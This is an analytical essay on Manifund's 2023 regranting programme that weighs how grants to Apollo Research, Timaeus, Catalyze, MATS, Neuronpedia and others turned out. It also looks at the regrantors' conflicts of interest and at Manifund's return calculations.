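It's hard to see what his money added. Apollo estimated that each new researcher would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, so $9,999 would pay for two or three weeks of one person. It wasn't much of a signal either, since Hume and Hubinger had already committed thirty times as much. Apollo also had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Chen wondered whether regrantors should leave a group like this to bigger funders and focus on backing new projects first. Apollo answered that its popularity had hurt it by causing funder chicken, but that is a reason for someone to make a very large grant, which Abramovitch couldn't do.

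His write-up may have been more useful than his money. He praised Apollo's team and its focus on deception, but found Apollo expensive per person and couldn't understand why the two big funders didn't fund it fully. He also worried that nobody was deciding how much Apollo should receive in total. Still, he said he would bet that in 18 months to two years, Apollo would have outperformed most grants per dollar.

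By December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was testing models for leading AI companies before release and advising them on their safety policies. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* lists a later grant of $2,178,700. Manifund now counts Apollo among Abramovitch's good early grants, and his judgement was sound, but Apollo would almost certainly have done just as well without his $9,999. Apollo eventually closed its Manifund project page, explaining that it had forgotten about the page for a long time.

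### The message tests

The $16,650 for Rethink Priorities had a clearer effect. Effective altruists had argued for years about whether to present their work as "effective altruism", "longtermism" or the reduction of particular risks, with very little evidence about how the public would react. In Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, David Moss, who managed the research team, explained that many organisations would find the answer slightly useful, but none would find it useful enough to pay for alone.

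Abramovitch found it hard to believe nobody had done this already. He didn't know the researchers and relied partly on a strong recommendation from Peter Wildeford, who preferred the project to another that Abramovitch was considering. But Wildeford led the team that would do the work. He said so on the project page and put in some of his own money, which counts in his favour. Abramovitch didn't mention the connection in his write-up.

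Five donors gave a total of $26,800. Chen had offered half of the minimum before Abramovitch contributed. According to a comment under the results, Open Philanthropy then saw the project on Manifund and paid for the rest. Such direct evidence that small grants drew in a large funder is unusual.

The first three studies surveyed about 4,700 adults in the United States and Britain. Rethink Priorities found that longtermism was consistently less popular than the alternatives, whether people saw the name, a description or both. In the British study, it estimated that about 70% of people would choose even the next least popular option over longtermism. AI safety and reducing global catastrophic risks did well. Traders on Manifold got four out of six predictions about the results wrong.

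Abramovitch had worried that people would treat the findings as more conclusive than they were. The researchers shared that concern and warned that a different description of longtermism might do better. In a follow-up, Devangana Prasad (2025) recommended avoiding the phrase "doing good better", a familiar effective altruist slogan, because messages that contained it did worse. Moss reported that this line of research had influenced changes to the front page of effectivealtruism.org.

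### The AltX loan

Manifund also lent $300,000 to AltX, three times what Abramovitch gave away as a regrantor. In its review of 2023, Manifund listed the loan among its unusual financial experiments, along with a loan of the same size to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. It said it felt aligned with both borrowers, found their plans compelling and earned "a nice return" on each loan. It also admitted that traders on a prediction market had seemed to think the idea was bad. It gave no interest rate or dates.

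The loan gave Manifund a financial interest in Abramovitch's company while it also set his budget and could veto his grants. Manifund didn't discuss this conflict of interest. The review that reported the loan also praised his grant to Bloom and thanked him for his feedback on the text. Lending charitable money to a crypto trading firm so soon after FTX collapsed was also a bold choice.

There is no sign that the loan affected any grant. None of the eight went to AltX, and Abramovitch still criticized a grant to Manifold, a company related to his lender. He wrote on Manifund that it was one of the Long-Term Future Fund's worst grants, because a private company with investors shouldn't need charity. But Manifund's write-up form covers only regrantors' ties to recipients, so it wouldn't reveal a tie between a regrantor and Manifund itself.

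Abramovitch disclosed conflicts of the kind the form covers. He said he might hire one of the developmental interpretability researchers as a consultant. After Manifund gave him another $100,000 in 2025, he put $20,000 into CaML, a project to make AI systems value animals, and disclosed that he sat on its board and had helped write its application.

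## Ryan Kidd and the other small-budget regrantors

Kidd also funded people he knew, but he mostly knew them through MATS, the training programme he co-directed, so he had seen some of them work before he had money to grant. He spent his whole $50,000 on five grants.

| Recipient or project | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental interpretability (later Timaeus) | Studying how structure forms inside neural networks during training | $20,000 |
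| Catalyze Impact | Pilot of an incubator for AI safety research organisations | $15,000 |
| Cadenza Labs | A research group with its own interpretability agenda | $5,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | AI policy work | $5,000 |
| Apart Research | Expanding its AI safety research internationally | $5,000 |

On his Manifund profile, Kidd says he wants to fund neglected AI safety work that may not be profitable in the near term. He also invites proposals for new nonprofits, start-up incubators, and shared offices outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London. His grants fit this list well, but he must have updated the list after making them, because it gives Timaeus and Catalyze as examples of what he is looking for. His write-up for Catalyze is better evidence of his thinking at the time. In it, he argued that the field needed more organisations to employ the people programmes like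 MATS were training and to pursue neglected lines of research.

Kidd doesn't seem to have posted reasons for the three $5,000 grants. Cadenza's separate agenda fits his interest in neglected research, and his profile lists governing dangerous technology as another priority, which would cover the policy institute. He gave Apart another $10,000 in 2025, so he was presumably happy with the first grant.

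Kidd gave $40,000 of his $50,000 to teams that included a former MATS scholar, either Jesse Hoogland or Kay Kozaronek. Hoogland led the developmental interpretability project. Kozaronek co-founded Cadenza and then helped start Catalyze.

### Developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, whereas most interpretability research examines the network afterwards. Its founders suspected that much of this structure forms in abrupt reorganisations called phase transitions. If so, researchers might be able to spot a dangerous ability as it appears.

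Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect such jumps. Suppose a network could reach several solutions to a task, each with an average error *L* per training example. Each solution also has a complexity, *λ*, which is low if many settings of the network's weights would work about equally well. After *n* examples, an idealised learner selects the solution with the lowest value of roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*. When *n* is small, this can be a simple solution with a fairly high error. But *n* grows much faster than log *n*, so the learner eventually switches to a more accurate and more complex solution. Ordinary training doesn't follow this formula exactly, so researchers had to test whether real networks behave this way.

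Hoogland, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and two colleagues proposed to spend six months checking. According to the project page on Manifund, they would start with models that researchers already partly understood. They would look for sudden changes in error and complexity during training, identify the weights involved, and compare the results with the structures found in the finished model. They also planned to assess confidentially whether their research could make AI more capable. They had no other funding yet, but had applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

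Hubinger gave the first $100,000. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Richardson calls this the ideal case for regranting, because a donor may know that Hubinger is an expert but not which of his former students to fund. Kidd, Abramovitch and Weinberg then brought the total to $143,200, with Kidd giving $20,000, Abramovitch $10,000 and Weinberg the remaining $13,200.

Kidd wrote that he still didn't entirely grasp the research after reading several of the team's posts and watching several of their talks. One reason he funded the team was that Hoogland had impressed him at MATS, partly by engaging well with criticism. He had also recently met Murfet at a conference in Australia. He knew from MATS that many physicists and mathematicians wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way in, and this agenda needed their skills. He also liked the prospect of a dedicated AI safety lab in Australia,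 where he had done his physics PhD.

Timing also mattered, because the team told Kidd they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and larger funders seemed slower or more reluctant. Hoogland estimated that one paper would cost $40,000, roughly a year of an assistant's time. Kidd paid for half a paper and invited other regrantors to fund another half.

Richardson counts the number of regrantors in the project's favour, because several experts had judged it worth funding. But the four judgements weren't independent. Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement and grant, and Manifund says that Weinberg and Kidd both added money because of them. Support from four regrantors is better than support from one, but here three of them were largely relying on one expert's opinion.

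### From $143,200 to $160 million

The team launched as Timaeus in October 2023. Later that autumn it received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Richardson puts at $500,000 and Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) puts at $455,000. Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus joined researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute in June 2026 to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later it became Resolution because a friend's start-up already had that name, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides this into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing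 needs.

The research seems to have gone well. Timaeus' later funding application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, says the 2023 work validated the team's approach. Richardson agreed, though he admitted he was poorly placed to judge the science. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher with no part in the grant, reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), the post by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues that introduced the agenda, and called the agenda one of the most interesting around. But Resolution itself says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers build the most advanced models.

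Manifund estimated how much credit the 2023 regrantors can take for this by treating Timaeus as a start-up and the regrants as shares in it. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's total budget of $5.2 million up to then.

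The 20% is reasonable, perhaps low, since four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus. The rest of the calculation is too generous. Manifund assumes Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year, but it doesn't reduce the early investors' share as later investors buy in. If the fraction were 20%, three more years of sales would cut the $7.6 million to about $3.9 million. Counting only the $108 million base, without dilution, gives about $5.2 million, so the programme would just break even.

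Better arithmetic also wouldn't make a grant comparable to a start-up's valuation, which is an estimate of what the company will earn. Somebody still has to spend the grant well, and Resolution might spend $160 million and find nothing useful. The calculation also gives early donors the same credit whether or not Timaeus would have found the money elsewhere.

Timaeus probably would have been funded without the regrantors. Richardson thought so, and Timaeus had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund when they made their grants. But Hoogland said the money let the team start months earlier, and he was "pretty sure" that public backing played a significant role in securing the later grants. Manifund (2025) says the comments by Hubinger and Kidd likely helped. In a later post, Manifund instead credits the comments by Hubinger, Abramovitch and Weinberg. Only Hubinger is on both lists,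 and he had a large budget.

Kidd can take credit for about half a year of a research assistant's work, which he funded when the team had a week to decide, and perhaps a little credit for the next grant. That is a good return on $20,000. The three small-budget regrantors together gave $43,200, less than a third of the total, and none of them started the funding.

One reader of Manifund's calculation suggested that a more practical way to reward early funders would be for a large funder to pay them back whenever it later supports the same project. Small funders would then have less reason to hold off in the hope that someone else will fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar with some of its advisers.

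Despite its early success, Timaeus also struggled to raise money on Manifund, where it later asked for $670,000 for four follow-up projects and got $80,680. Larger funders kept the organisation going. Timaeus (2026) reported in *Final update and close-out* that two of the projects had led to papers, but that it never built a planned detector for hidden behaviours or started a study of the ways long prompts can defeat a model's safeguards.

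### The incubator

Kidd had seen many MATS scholars and alumni who wanted to start organisations, but most had no business experience and didn't know suitable co-founders. Catalyze planned to pair them up and teach them how to run a start-up. Kidd saw nobody else preparing to do this.

He had plenty of reservations. Two of the three people running Catalyze had little experience building organisations, and none had much experience choosing AI safety projects. He also worried that the incubator might help start companies that did more to advance AI than to make it safe, and that there might not yet be enough good researchers to found many organisations. He advised the team to run a small trial first and to recruit another adviser with grantmaking experience.

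Kidd set the grant at $15,000 to keep Catalyze going for three months at $5,000 a month. He thought that was more than enough time to hear from a larger funder. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because the money could keep the team together even though it couldn't pay for an incubator. Catalyze was still operating in late 2024, and Kidd was still advising it.

In 2024 Manifund gave Kidd $250,000, five times his first budget, and he adjusted his standards for grants to match. Before giving $39,000 to an AI safety textbook, he asked whether it was better than a project he would have given a fifth as much, $7,800, the year before.

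### MATS and Kidd's two roles

Kidd also used Manifund to raise money for MATS, which collected $190,178 there in 2023 from six donors and two regrantors, nearly four times his own regranting budget. Hume gave $150,000 of this. He told Manifund he was impressed by the people he had met through MATS, citing Marius Hobbhahn, whose research there influenced Anthropic's interpretability team before he co-founded Apollo Research.

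The other regrantor was Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic. Manifund praised MATS by remarking that both men seemed willing to pay for the talent it brought to their company and field. However, this also meant that two Anthropic employees were using charitable money to train people Anthropic might hire.

Kidd later reported that the donations had paid for 8.5 extra scholars, at $22,400 each. MATS may not have needed regrantors to fund them. At one point Kidd told donors that the winter programme no longer seemed short of money, then reversed himself when more mentors became available. Becker had doubted that MATS especially needed regranting, and by 2025 Manifund had come to a similar view. It said it was less excited by Hubinger's grant to MATS than by his grants to the less visible and less well-funded people he had mentored there, including Hoogland.

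Kidd's two roles overlapped most when he funded MATS alumni. In the Catalyze write-up, he disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser, that Kozaronek was a former scholar, and that Catalyze hoped to use a London office he had co-founded. He also noted that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve, so he had an interest in their success. He had the same interest in Hoogland's success, but in the Timaeus write-up he mentioned the MATS connection only to say that he didn't consider it a conflict of interest.

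Kidd disclosed his conflicts of interest more fully in late 2024, when he offered to fund part of a study of how much good AI safety organisations do. He listed his posts at MATS and the London office and his advisory roles, including the one at Catalyze, and added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of the projects he funded. He called these "obvious conflicts of interest" and asked the researcher to publish the key results so that others could check them. He also left part of the cost for other donors.

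This disclosure is more candid than most, and the five grants account for Kidd's entire budget, so none of it went to MATS. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and he made his fullest statement more than a year after his largest 2023 grant.

### Chen and Weinberg

Chen spent half his budget on strangers' proposals from the open call. According to Manifund, he backed Lantern Bioworks, Sophia Pung, Neuronpedia and Holly Elmore. He valued the call because it turned up projects that he and the other regrantors would otherwise never have seen.

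Lantern, the company whose proposal reached the top of Hacker News, wanted to recreate a genetically modified mouth bacterium that might prevent tooth decay. It raised $40,600 from ten sources, including two regrantors, Chen and Freeman. Because Lantern was a business, Manifund took a right to future shares instead of making a donation. Lantern obtained the bacterium and began giving it to people, including Manifund staff, who disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

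Neuronpedia's first funding was a grant of only $2,500 in July 2023, but Manifund (2026) now lists it among the programme's best grants. The project began as a game and became a set of free tools for studying the internals of AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use these tools. Neuronpedia also worked with Bloom, Abramovitch's most successful recipient, and later received funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders.

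As with Bloom, the work that succeeded differed somewhat from the proposal. But Chen has a stronger claim than Kidd to having been early, because nobody had funded Neuronpedia before him. He also found it without relevant connections, which partly answers the complaint at launch that regrantors would keep funding their own circle.

Weinberg's best-known grant is $13,200 for Timaeus, about a quarter of her budget. Manifund still mentions it when describing her as a regrantor. She had no special knowledge of the research and relied on Hubinger. The grant shows she was willing to act quickly on good advice, but it is weak evidence of how well she would choose on her own. She has since founded a conference called The Curve and become a senior programme manager at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups.

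### Kleinwaks, Araujo and Sempere

Kleinwaks put $41,700, more than four-fifths of her budget, into one biosecurity project. One part dealt with clinical metagenomics, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample so that doctors can identify an infection without first guessing what it is. The other dealt with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs and appears to be much safer for people than ordinary germicidal light.

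The recipients wanted to submit a proposal to the British government by October. According to Manifund, Kleinwaks thought a short, fairly cheap project had a good chance of winning official support for something important, an opportunity she rarely saw in biosecurity. She could also fund all of it immediately. Because she worked on far-UVC at 1Day Sooner, she was better placed to judge the project than any of the AI researchers among the regrantors.

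Becker had found the project, but he had a conflict of interest with one of the recipients, so he recommended it to Kleinwaks and gave nothing himself. The resulting grant was nearly as large as Becker's entire budget, which counts against his gloomy verdict on his own network. It made up over 40% of the $97,000 that Manifund counted for biosecurity in 2023. Manifund's later list of successes covers only AI safety, so it doesn't show whether the project persuaded the British government.

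Araujo's best-documented grant was much smaller, matching Becker's $1,500 for Alexa Pan's explainer on China's CNCERT/CC. They had found her through their Aurora Scholarship, for which they invited nine people recommended by a trusted source. Manifund was especially impressed that they had looked for applicants instead of waiting for proposals. That initiative may have mattered more than the amount, since Araujo was chosen as a regrantor partly for his international contacts.

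Sempere is easier to trace as a recipient, through ALERT, than as a regrantor. Manifund's review of 2023 says that Manifund approved him but doesn't mention any grant he made, so it's unclear whether he followed through on the unusual ideas in his profile.

### Gavin Leech

Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb, is also on Manifund's list of past regrantors, but he almost certainly did not hold one of the 2023 budgets. He is not among the regrantors Manifund announced or approved that year, and the only gift from that period on his profile is $5,000 to ALERT. Manifund's 2023 review lists a "Gavin L" who gave $5,000 among its top individual donors, a group it counts separately from regrantors.

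Leech had worked on ALERT's predecessor and called it his most important project of the previous year. He said he had personally confirmed that both organisations and volunteers wanted something like it. He praised Sempere's honesty and clarity, and gave the money despite saying that Sempere lacked some other qualities the job needed. In 2024, regrantors including Kidd funded Leech's survey of AI safety research. Leech became a regrantor in Manifund's 2025 round, and his first grants that year included $10,000 for a philosopher's attempt to train AI systems in something like virtue.
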